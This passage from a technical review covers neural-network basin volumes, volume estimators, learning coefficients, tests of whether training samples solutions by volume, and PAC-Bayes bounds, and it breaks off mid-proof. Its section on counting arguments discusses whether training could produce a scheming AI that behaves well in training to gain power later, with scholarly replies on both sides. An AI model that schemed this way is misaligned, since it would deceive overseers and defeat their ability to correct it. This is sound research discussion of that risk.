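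*When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022) suggests neural networks as a future application. Their solutions usually form continuous families, however, and a single solution in such a family has a basin of attraction with zero volume. We therefore have to measure regions instead of counting points, and researchers use the word "basin" for at least three kinds of region:

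- **The region that flows to a minimum** contains the starting points from which gradient descent reaches a given solution or connected group of solutions.
- **The nearby low-loss region** contains the settings around a solution whose loss is below some cutoff.
- **The region of nearly equal behaviour** contains the settings around a trained network whose outputs are close to that network's own outputs.

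The two-unit network with the single requirement f(1) = 1 shows the difference. One solution is a₁ = w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, w₂ = −1. Changing a₂ to 5 keeps the loss at zero, so the new setting is in the low-loss region, but the network behaves differently because f(−1) changes from 0 to 5. Gradient descent from a₁ = w₁ = 0.1, with a₂ = 0 and w₂ = −1, converges to the original solution even though the loss at that starting point is 0.98.

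Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, mainly study the region of nearly equal behaviour. They compare two networks by the KL divergence between their output probabilities. If the trained network gives its possible answers probabilities p_j and the other network gives them q_j, the divergence on that input is

Σ p_j·ln(p_j/q_j)

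The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the probabilities match. Changing two probabilities from 50% each to 43% and 57% gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Scherlis and Belrose usually require the average over a set of inputs to stay below 0.01. Because this is an average, a network could differ by almost 10 nats on one input in a thousand and still be in the region.

### Measuring the radius in random directions

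Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, introduced the estimator that Scherlis and Belrose build on. In two dimensions, a thin slice of a region has an area proportional to the square of its radius r, so the whole area is π times the average of r² over all directions. In N dimensions the same reasoning gives

V = ω_N × (average of r^N over all directions)

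where ω_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The procedure is:

1. Choose a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Find the distance r at which the loss or KL divergence reaches the cutoff, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
3. Repeat for many directions, average r^N and multiply by ω_N.

Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions and a loss cutoff of 0.1. The method only requires running the network at different weights, without further training.

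It also measures only a star domain, the part of the region that straight lines from the trained network can reach without crossing the cutoff. In the one-unit network, the solutions near the hyperbola aw = 1 form an infinitely long strip, but with ε = 0.01, no straight line from a = w = 1 stays inside the strip beyond about a = 2.04. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the estimate therefore understates the volume of the full region.

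### Why typical estimates are far too small

Even if straight lines can reach all of a region, sampling a realistic number of directions can greatly underestimate its volume. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half has a volume of 10^500 ω_N, the product of its radii times ω_N.

A random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes and half along the long ones. The distance to the boundary in that direction satisfies

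1/r² ≈ ½·(1/1²) + ½·(1/10²) = 0.505

so r is about 1.41. Raising this to the 1,000th power gives an estimate of about 10^148 ω_N, which is 352 orders of magnitude too small. The short axes dominate because moving only a little way along them is enough to cross the boundary.

The average over all directions is still exactly right. Almost all of it comes from directions with about 99% of their squared length along the long axes, where r is about 7.1. These directions are so rare that a sample of 3,000 will practically never include one, so its estimate would usually still be more than 300 orders of magnitude too small.

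Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so the probability that it is too high by m or more orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the result as a lower bound and prefer whichever version of the estimator gives the larger number.

They improve the estimate with preconditioning, which means choosing flat directions more often and correcting for that choice. In the example, we can multiply each random direction's components along the long axes by √10 and divide those along the short axes by √10. The resulting vector v typically has 99% of its squared length along the long axes, as required. Averaging r^N/|v|^N instead of r^N corrects for the uneven sampling, and for this ellipsoid every direction then gives exactly 10^500.

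For a real network, nobody knows the ideal stretching. Scherlis and Belrose estimate it from the records that Adam, a common optimiser, keeps of the size of each weight's past gradients. This clearly raised their volume estimates. They were surprised to find that, in a network with 4,810 weights, using the full matrix of curvatures worked much worse than using only its diagonal.

### Estimates for trained networks

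Pythia 31M is a small public language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from its initialisation distribution would land in the region around the trained model, at a cutoff of 0.01 nats, with a probability of about

1 in 10^(3.6×10^8)

This is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, or almost twelve zeros per weight. The region's probability depends on its width and on how far its weights lie from the centre of the prior. If a single weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, an interval of width 0.1 has a probability of about 4% when centred at 0, but only 0.0013% when centred at 4.

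The estimate also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia 31M the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power N/2, so a cutoff ten times looser would multiply the probability by about 10^(15 million).

Huang and colleagues compared networks that generalize well with "poisoned" networks, which they trained using an added loss term that rewarded wrong answers on images outside the training set. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary network reached 97.1% test accuracy and the poisoned one 28.2%. Huang and colleagues estimated that the low-loss regions around solutions that generalize well were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around solutions that generalize poorly.

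A modest difference in width can produce such a ratio. Their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights, and in that many dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 9% increases its volume by about 10,000 orders of magnitude.

Scherlis and Belrose found the same ordering for a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the smaller region of nearly equal behaviour, with and without preconditioning. The difference also appeared when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, which both networks classified well. Such a check can therefore flag a possible problem without access to the inputs on which a network fails.

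However, the poisoned networks had to learn extra wrong labels, and their volumes may be smaller because of that additional information. Networks that generalise badly for other reasons therefore might not have small volumes.

The estimated volume also fell during training. For Pythia 31M it dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, because a network that has learned more should need its weights set more precisely. The poisoned ConvNeXt's volume was larger than the ordinary network's for much of training and fell below it only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's loss on new images also became clearly worse.

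They caution that they don't know how close any of these estimates is to the true value. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* argues that numerical errors don't matter when they are smaller than the differences between volumes. This is reasonable if two regions have similar shapes, but if one is more elongated, the estimates can rank them in the wrong order. A ball of radius 2 in 1,000 dimensions has a volume of 10^301 ω_N, which the estimator measures exactly. The ellipsoid above is 199 orders of magnitude larger, but without preconditioning its estimated volume would be about 150 orders of magnitude smaller than the ball's.

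### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where different weights can give the same function, measures how the volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the region around a single solution. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose true loss is within c of the loss at the solution. As c approaches zero,

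V(c) ~ c^λ

apart from a constant factor and sometimes a logarithmic one. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to specify the smaller region.

If the loss curves upwards in all N directions, λ is N/2. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within c of the minimum form a disc of radius √c and area πc, so λ = 1.

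The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with loss at most c have an area of

4√c·(1 + ½·ln(1/c))

Here λ = ½, and the logarithm appears because the two flat lines cross.

| Tolerance c | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

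The one-unit network also has λ = ½ at its solutions, but without the logarithm, because its loss is flat along a single curve and rises away from it. The exponent therefore reflects the continuous families of equivalent solutions, which the number of weights does not capture.

A low λ doesn't necessarily mean a simple function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. If the loss is the mean squared error and the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, the loss is within a tolerance of 0.0001 over 56% of the weight's range when f₂ is the target, but over only 0.13% when f₁ is. They call the example contrived, but it shows that the architecture determines which functions get the most volume.

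The exponent λ alone also doesn't determine the volume at a particular tolerance, because it leaves out the constant factor. If one region has volume 10^(−9)·√c at tolerance c and another has volume c, the first has the lower λ (1/2 rather than 1) but is smaller at every tolerance above 10^(−18).

### How well estimators recover known coefficients

To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It takes small gradient steps with added random noise, and in their version a weak pull keeps the weights near the trained network. The estimate is

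λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average training loss during the walk − training loss at the start)

where n is the number of training examples. If the network has many flat directions, the noise raises the loss only a little and λ̂ is low. For 50,000 examples, n/ln n is about 4,621, so an average rise of 0.01 gives λ̂ ≈ 46.

Researchers can check this method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, because Aoyagi derived their coefficients exactly in 2024. Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million weights.

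*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) made the test stricter by also generating solutions with different coefficients within the same network. It compared five samplers. Each seemed able to give the right answer on average at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. RMSPropSGLD, a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

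The errors also depended on the kind of solution. SGLD underestimated λ at the solutions with the most freedom to vary but was accurate at more typical ones, where the adaptive samplers overestimated it. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test the typical solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact λ in larger networks takes too much computation.

No theorem explains why the samplers work this well. Existing guarantees usually require that the gradient not grow too quickly as the weights move away from a solution, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. They also found that, in a small language model, SGLD with a bad step size could return plausible but inaccurate values, while RMSPropSGLD failed visibly when the step size was too large.

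More recent work still does not provide exact learning coefficients for ordinary deep networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) proposes another estimator and warns that a network saved midway through training may not be at a minimum, in which case the definition of λ may not apply. The paper therefore treats measurements on such networks as properties of the loss at a particular scale.

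For networks without known coefficients, Lau and colleagues mainly compare estimates between similar networks. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy.

### Rescaling and the choice of prior

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) argues that many measures of flatness depend on how a network represents its function. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network can make the loss around a solution arbitrarily steep without changing the network's function.

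In the one-unit network, the loss is (aw − 1)². Its largest curvature is 4 at a = w = 1 and about 20,000 at a = 100 and w = 0.01, although the network computes the same function at both points. A sharp minimum can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one.

Dinh and colleagues also prove that the connected low-loss region around any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Ordinary volume therefore can't be used to compare these minima. The proof takes a small box of low-loss weight settings around the minimum and rescales it repeatedly. If the two layers have the same number of weights, every rescaled box has the same volume, and a large enough scaling factor keeps the boxes from overlapping, so their total volume is infinite. If one layer has more weights, rescaling can make a single box arbitrarily large.

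Two papers avoid part of this problem by measuring flatness differently. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that flatness doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates if we state how we measure distance and convert that measure correctly when we change coordinates. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly argues that we should compare flatness relative to each network's own parameter space. Neither paper identifies a single correct measure of distance.

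The local learning coefficient λ avoids the rescaling problem because it is an exponent. A smooth, invertible change of weights that preserves the loss multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which can change V(c) but not λ.

A fixed prior solves the problem of infinite volume, because its total probability is 1. If a and w are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the infinitely long strip |aw − 1| ≤ 0.1 with w > 0 has a probability of about 1.3%. Scherlis and Belrose use the initialisation distribution as the prior, because they found regions of infinite ordinary volume in practice too. For example, some pixels were never used in their test images of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value.

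With a prior over the weights, the probability of a region is well defined, but it doesn't depend on the function alone. In the one-unit network, a = 100 and w = 0.01 give the same function as a = w = 1, but the prior density there is about 10^2171 times lower. The probability also depends on the choice of prior. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability of the entire strip from 1.3% to about 2 × 10^(−41).

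### What other regions may contain

The share of the near-optimal set that a region occupies is the region's volume divided by the volume of the whole set. The Pythia figure estimates the region's volume, but nobody knows the volume of the whole set. The tiny probability therefore doesn't show that the trained model is unusual among models with equally low loss.

Local volume also leaves out the copies of a network that differ only in the order of their units. If the prior treats the units alike, we can correct for this by multiplying the local volume by the number of copies. To include solutions that compute different functions, we would need to find their regions and measure them too.

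The number of regions can matter more than their individual sizes. Suppose every region of good solutions is 10^10,000 times larger than every region of bad ones. If there are 10^10,001 times as many bad regions as good ones, the bad regions still have ten times the total volume. Huang and colleagues' comparison therefore can't establish that most near-optimal networks generalise well. Using it to predict what training will produce would also require evidence that training favours regions in proportion to their volume.

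A large local volume doesn't show that a behaviour is forced either, because measuring one region, even exactly, doesn't show how near-optimal networks elsewhere behave.

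## Whether training picks solutions in proportion to their volume

If training reached each kind of solution in proportion to its volume, we could predict the results of training from volume estimates, without listing the solutions. Training comes close to this proportion in some experiments on small networks, but in others it reaches much better solutions than random sampling from all those that fit the training data.

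### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalise because well-generalising solutions fill most of the low-loss volume. This explanation also assumes that training picks solutions in proportion to their volume, and either claim could be true without the other.

The claim about training has a strong and a weak form. Let Π(B | R) be the share of the near-optimal set's prior volume that lies in a region B. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior, the prior restricted to weights that fit the data. Guess and Check samples exactly from this posterior by drawing weights from the prior until a draw fits. As before, T(B) is the probability that a training run ends in B.

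- **Strong form:** T(B) = Π(B | R) for every region B. The chance that a training run produces some behaviour would then equal the behaviour's share of the volume, however rare the behaviour is.
- **Weak form:** training reaches broad groups of solutions, such as those that generalise well and those that don't, roughly in proportion to their volumes. Volume estimates would then show which group dominates when the volumes differ enormously, but not whether a behaviour appears in one run in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

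The strong form of the claim is false for the two-unit network whose only requirement is f(1) = 1. The table compares the share of solutions with f(−1) = 0 by volume with the share found by training with very small steps.

| Standard deviation of the prior and starting weights | Share of the fitting volume | Share of successful training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 38% |
| 1 | 41% | 38% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% |

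A run succeeds if at least one unit starts with w > 0 and a > −w. Multiplying all the starting weights by the same positive number doesn't change whether this holds, so the training share stays the same. The volume share does change, because the prior density at the solutions depends on the prior's scale, so the two shares nearly agree at a standard deviation of 1 only by coincidence.

### A million training runs against the posterior

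Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions for a realistic task. They used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection to train a network to tell even digits from odd ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and they trained it a million times. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which still allows 2^100, or about 10^30, functions.

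Guess and Check can't fit 10,000 labels, so the researchers approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As the layers of a randomly initialised network get wider, the joint distribution of its outputs on any set of inputs approaches a normal distribution. Conditioning that distribution on the training labels gives a posterior that the researchers could sample directly, without searching for weights, and they drew a million samples from it.

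The two samples had 913 functions in common. These functions appeared in 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws, and a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each sample. A function's probabilities in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for the training runs and 1.61% for the posterior draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, and with a network that classified film reviews.

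This is good evidence that functions common under one distribution are also common under the other, but it provides little information about functions too rare to appear in a million runs. A factor of ten also matters a great deal when estimating how often a dangerous behaviour will appear.

The posterior is also an approximation, because the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wenzel and others, who found larger differences when they sampled finite-width networks. In the main comparison, the posterior also gave more weight to outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images, whereas Guess and Check only requires the correct sign. This preference may make networks drawn from the posterior more like trained ones.

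### Guess and Check on small tasks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by running Guess and Check. They used only 16 MNIST images from two classes, because a network that labelled the images at random would get all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each extra image would double the expected number of attempts. They compared the random networks with ones trained by stochastic gradient descent.

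Chiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of network at matched values of a normalised loss, because a ReLU classifier can lower its unnormalised loss by scaling up its weights. At the same normalised loss, the networks had similar test accuracy. They concluded that generalisation depends mainly on the architecture and only secondarily on the optimiser.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually large range. Such weights produce large outputs, so the network's loss is almost zero as soon as it classifies every training image correctly. For example, if the correct class's output is 20 higher than the other class's, the loss on that image is about 2 × 10^(−9) and the gradient is just as small, so training effectively stops.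 If the gap is only 1, the loss is 0.31 and training keeps widening the gap.

Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 networks with each method, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 perfectly. Average test accuracy was:

| Method | Weights between −1 and 1 | Standard starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% | about the same |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 83.6% | 96.3% |

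The scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect which class a ReLU network without biases picks, so it makes no difference to Guess and Check.

They also started training from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted every training image. Further training still improved test accuracy in almost every case. Gradient descent can therefore start from a network drawn at random from those that fit the training images and move to a less typical part of that set.

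The effect of width also depended on how the loss was normalised. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, and found that Guess and Check improved with width at a fixed normalised loss. Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how quickly the output can change with the input, and found that Guess and Check got worse with width. Peleg and Hein therefore relied on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. As networks got wider, it stayed about level for Guess and Check but rose for gradient descent. In deeper networks, Guess and Check got worse, and gradient descent either got worse or stayed about the same.

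These results count against even the weak form of the volume hypothesis on these tasks. Guess and Check had an error rate of 17.2%, much higher than the 3.7% from training, though both are far below the 50% of random labelling. But the tasks had two classes and at most 32 training images, and the hypothesis might hold only with more data.

### Density estimates that favour volume

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) used a method from physics that estimates volumes without waiting for a random draw to fit the data. The test case was a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among parameter settings with zero training error or very low loss, those with very high test accuracy occupied the most volume.

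In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to networks with up to a million weights. They estimated how much volume lies at each combination of training loss and test performance, and called the logarithm of that volume "entropy". According to the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), networks from the high-volume states generally did better than those trained by stochastic gradient descent, and the advantage was larger in narrower networks.

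This supports the claim that good solutions fill most of the low-loss volume. It is also evidence that training does not sample solutions in proportion to their volume, because if it did, trained networks would do as well as the high-volume ones.

Work on grokking, in which a network generalises only long after fitting its training data, suggests the same thing. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that gradient-based training can trap networks in solutions that don't generalise, much as rapid cooling traps a liquid as glass. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), high-volume networks trained on modular arithmetic kept about 95% test accuracy after memorising new noisy data, while conventionally trained ones fell to about 75%. The two kinds of network can therefore differ in ways that the original test accuracy doesn't show.

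### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Theorems can settle the question in simpler models. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study the recovery of an unknown matrix W* from n measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of W*, with known weights. The learner represents its guess as a product of d weight matrices,

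W = W_d σ(W_(d−1) … σ(W₁))

where σ is an activation function, d is the depth and the inner dimension k is the width. There are fewer measurements than entries, so many matrices fit. To measure generalisation, they test W on weighted sums that are independent of the ones in the data.

To fill in a missing matrix entry, the learner needs an assumption about how the entries are related. Suppose it knows that the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1, 2 and that the bottom row starts with 2. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the last entry must be 4. The last entry could be anything if the entries are unrelated.

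**The width theorem** assumes that σ is antisymmetric, as the identity and tanh are, and meets mild regularity conditions. Under the prior, all weights are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, scaled as usual to keep outputs at a constant size at any width. For any fixed thresholds on training and generalisation loss, the probability that a Guess and Check solution generalises then approaches, as the network gets wider, the probability that a random draw generalises without seeing the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

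This is because a very wide product behaves like a matrix of independent normal entries. Some entries give no information about the others, so conditioning on the data doesn't help. Gradient descent does much better. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had already proved that it finds nearly the right matrix with high probability, for linear networks of depth two with small starting weights and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent.

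**The depth theorem** has narrower assumptions. It requires that the activation is linear, that W* has rank one and norm one, and that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most two. The prior is normal, with each draw rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices has norm one. Under these assumptions, the probability that a Guess and Check solution's generalisation loss exceeds a constant times the training threshold is at most proportional to 1/d. This holds because a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, and a matrix close to rank one that fits these measurements must be close to W*.

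The volume hypothesis therefore fails for wide networks and holds for deep ones, within the same family of models. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, the results of Guess and Check matched the theorems, even for leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers. But the theorems use different priors, and because their constants are unspecified, their conclusions are guaranteed only at sufficiently large width or depth. The width theorem also fixes the training threshold before the width, so it doesn't rule out that Guess and Check would succeed with a stricter threshold at each width.

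Ordinary ReLU networks don't necessarily follow the same pattern. Peleg and Hein found that Guess and Check did worse with deeper networks. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove that a random ReLU network that fits the training data generalises when there are enough examples and a much smaller network explains the data.

### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested dataset sizes between the very small ones used by Peleg and Hein and the much larger ones used by Yang and colleagues. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images from ten classes. Guess and Check would be infeasible here, since random guesses would match all 600 labels only once in 10^600 attempts.

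Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each +1 or −1. Let A be the number of training images a network classifies correctly and Q its test accuracy, and let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with those values. The Wang–Landau method estimates g up to a constant factor with a random walk:

1. Start at some weight setting. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a correction factor f to e, about 2.718.
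2. Flip a few weights (usually three to nine) and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). The walk always accepts a move to a pair that seems rarer, and often rejects a move to one that seems more common.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to that pair's visit count.
5. When the least-visited pair has close to the average number of visits, typically at least 80% of it, reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
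6. Stop when ln f has fallen from 1 to 2^(−17), after 17 such reductions.

If one pair has a million times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk will almost never visit the rarer one. Once the estimates are right, step 3 corrects for this difference, so the walk visits both pairs equally often. Equal visit counts are therefore a sign that the estimates are close to the true proportions.

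To save computation, Pakman and colleagues limited the search to at most five training errors and to a ten-percentage-point window of test accuracy chosen to contain the peak of g. They split the window into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk for each part on its own graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks exchange settings. The runs with 300 or 600 images still took between 11 and 27 days each.

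Among networks with no training errors, g falls so steeply on either side of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. The test accuracy there is therefore a good estimate of what Guess and Check would achieve. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent on the full training set, using a method adapted to binary weights. Each cell lists the random sampling accuracy first.

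| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
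| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 21–30 percentage points with 30 images to 5–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

This only partly reconciles the findings. Gradient descent was still ahead in every case at 600 images, while Yang and colleagues found high-volume networks ahead. To connect the two results, gradient descent's lead would have to keep shrinking until high-volume networks overtook it. Between 300 and 600 images, however, the lead grew for one of the six combinations, and for three of the six when training used small batches.

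The trend also depends on how one measures the gap. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this ratio gradient descent's advantage grew with more data. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6.

Binary weights may also be a problem, because almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated, and a walk that flips a few weights at a time can miss them. Visiting the pairs (A, Q) equally often doesn't prove that the walk has reached every group of networks within a pair. Pakman and colleagues ran one configuration four times independently to check how much their estimates varied, but all four runs could have missed the same networks.

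### Counting arguments for scheming

The choice between counting functions, measuring volume and measuring training probability is central to a dispute about advanced AI. A scheming system is one that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument that training might produce one:

1. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals.
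2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve nearly all of them.
3. More kinds of schemer than of non-schemer therefore earn high reward, so, other things being equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing than this strict one. In the looser version, there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility of getting one deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to think that training avoids all of them.

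Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the argument assigns equal probability to each kind of system without justification. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, because most functions that fit the training data do badly on other data.

The experiments above support this. For each way of weighting the possibilities, the table gives the expected test accuracy of a network that fits the training data. The first column of figures is based on the assumption that the network can produce every labelling of the test images.

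| Task | Functions counted equally | Weight volume | Training probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digits, 10,000 images (Mingard and colleagues) | 50% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Digits 0 or 7, 16 images (Peleg and Hein) | 50% | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| Ten digits, 600 images (Pakman and colleagues, base network) | 10% | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Predictions that count functions equally are badly wrong in every row. Predictions based on weight volume are much better, and almost exactly right in the first row.

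Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that a sound counting argument should count the weight settings or programs that implement each function, rather than the functions themselves. This counts simple functions more heavily and so correctly predicts generalisation. Counting arguments can still work on this view, but the number of possible goals is no longer enough to show which goals training is likely to produce.

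Suppose that a trillion goals (about 2^40) would each lead to scheming, and that it takes 40 bits to specify one of them. Each extra bit halves the volume, so schemers with one particular goal fill only 2^(−40) of the volume available to schemers in general. Adding up all the goals cancels this factor. The comparison then depends on two numbers that nobody knows for a real system: the bits needed for the machinery that all schemers share, and the bits needed to specify the intended goal. If they differ by ten bits, whichever solution needs fewer bits fills about a thousand times more volume.

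The comparison with overfitting is also limited, because ordinary testing reveals a network that overfits but may not reveal a schemer. The overfit network does badly on new test images, while a capable schemer would do well on the same tests as a system with the intended goals. If functions are defined by their labels on 100 test images, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the schemer and the intended system count as the same function. Trained networks' success on test data is therefore evidence against counting functions equally, but not direct evidence that schemers are rare.

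Even a reliable volume estimate wouldn't establish how likely training is to produce each kind of system. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, training gave an error rate about a fifth of what volume predicted. A shift of that size wouldn't change which kind of system is more likely if one had a thousand times more volume than the other, but it could if the volumes were close. The result could also depend on the path that training takes. Carlsmith's report considers, for example, whether a system acquires a long-term goal before or after it understands that it is in training.

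## PAC-Bayes bounds in place of a list

A volume estimate measures how much of the prior a set of networks fills, but not how well those networks do on new inputs. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds connect the two. They limit the average true error of a whole distribution over networks, and computing them doesn't require listing the networks.

### The bound and its terms

Let P be a prior over weights that doesn't depend on the training data, and let Q be any distribution over weights, including one chosen after seeing the data. Suppose that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that every loss lies between 0 and 1. Classification error qualifies, since it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every Q satisfies

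E_Q[L(θ)] ≤ E_Q[L̂(θ)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The terms are:

- E_Q[L(θ)], the average true error of networks drawn from Q
- E_Q[L̂(θ)], their average training error, which we can estimate by drawing some of them
- KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over draws from Q, in nats
- δ, the accepted risk that the training examples are so unusual that the bound fails

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) interprets the KL term as the amount of selection guided by the data. Suppose the prior P gives equal probability to 1,000 networks. The KL term is zero if Q equals P, and ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, if Q puts all its probability on a single network. If 100 of the networks fit the data equally well and Q is spread evenly over them, the term is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

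With real-valued weights and a continuous prior, the KL term is infinite if Q puts all its probability on a single network. So although the bound holds for every Q, it is useful only for distributions that spread over some volume of weight space, unless the weights are discrete.

### Why one event covers every distribution

The traditional way to cover many networks at once is the union bound. It gives each network on a list a share of the allowed failure probability δ, so it can't handle an uncountable set. The PAC-Bayes proof avoids the list. It measures the gap between a training error a and a true error b by the KL divergence between two biased coins:

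kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

1. **Start with one fixed network.** Its training error is rarely far from its true error. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that for n ≥ 8, the average of exp(n·kl(L̂(θ)‖L(θ))) over all possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. **Average over the prior.** Because P doesn't depend on the data, the same limit holds when we also average over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of the exponential is at most 2√n/δ.
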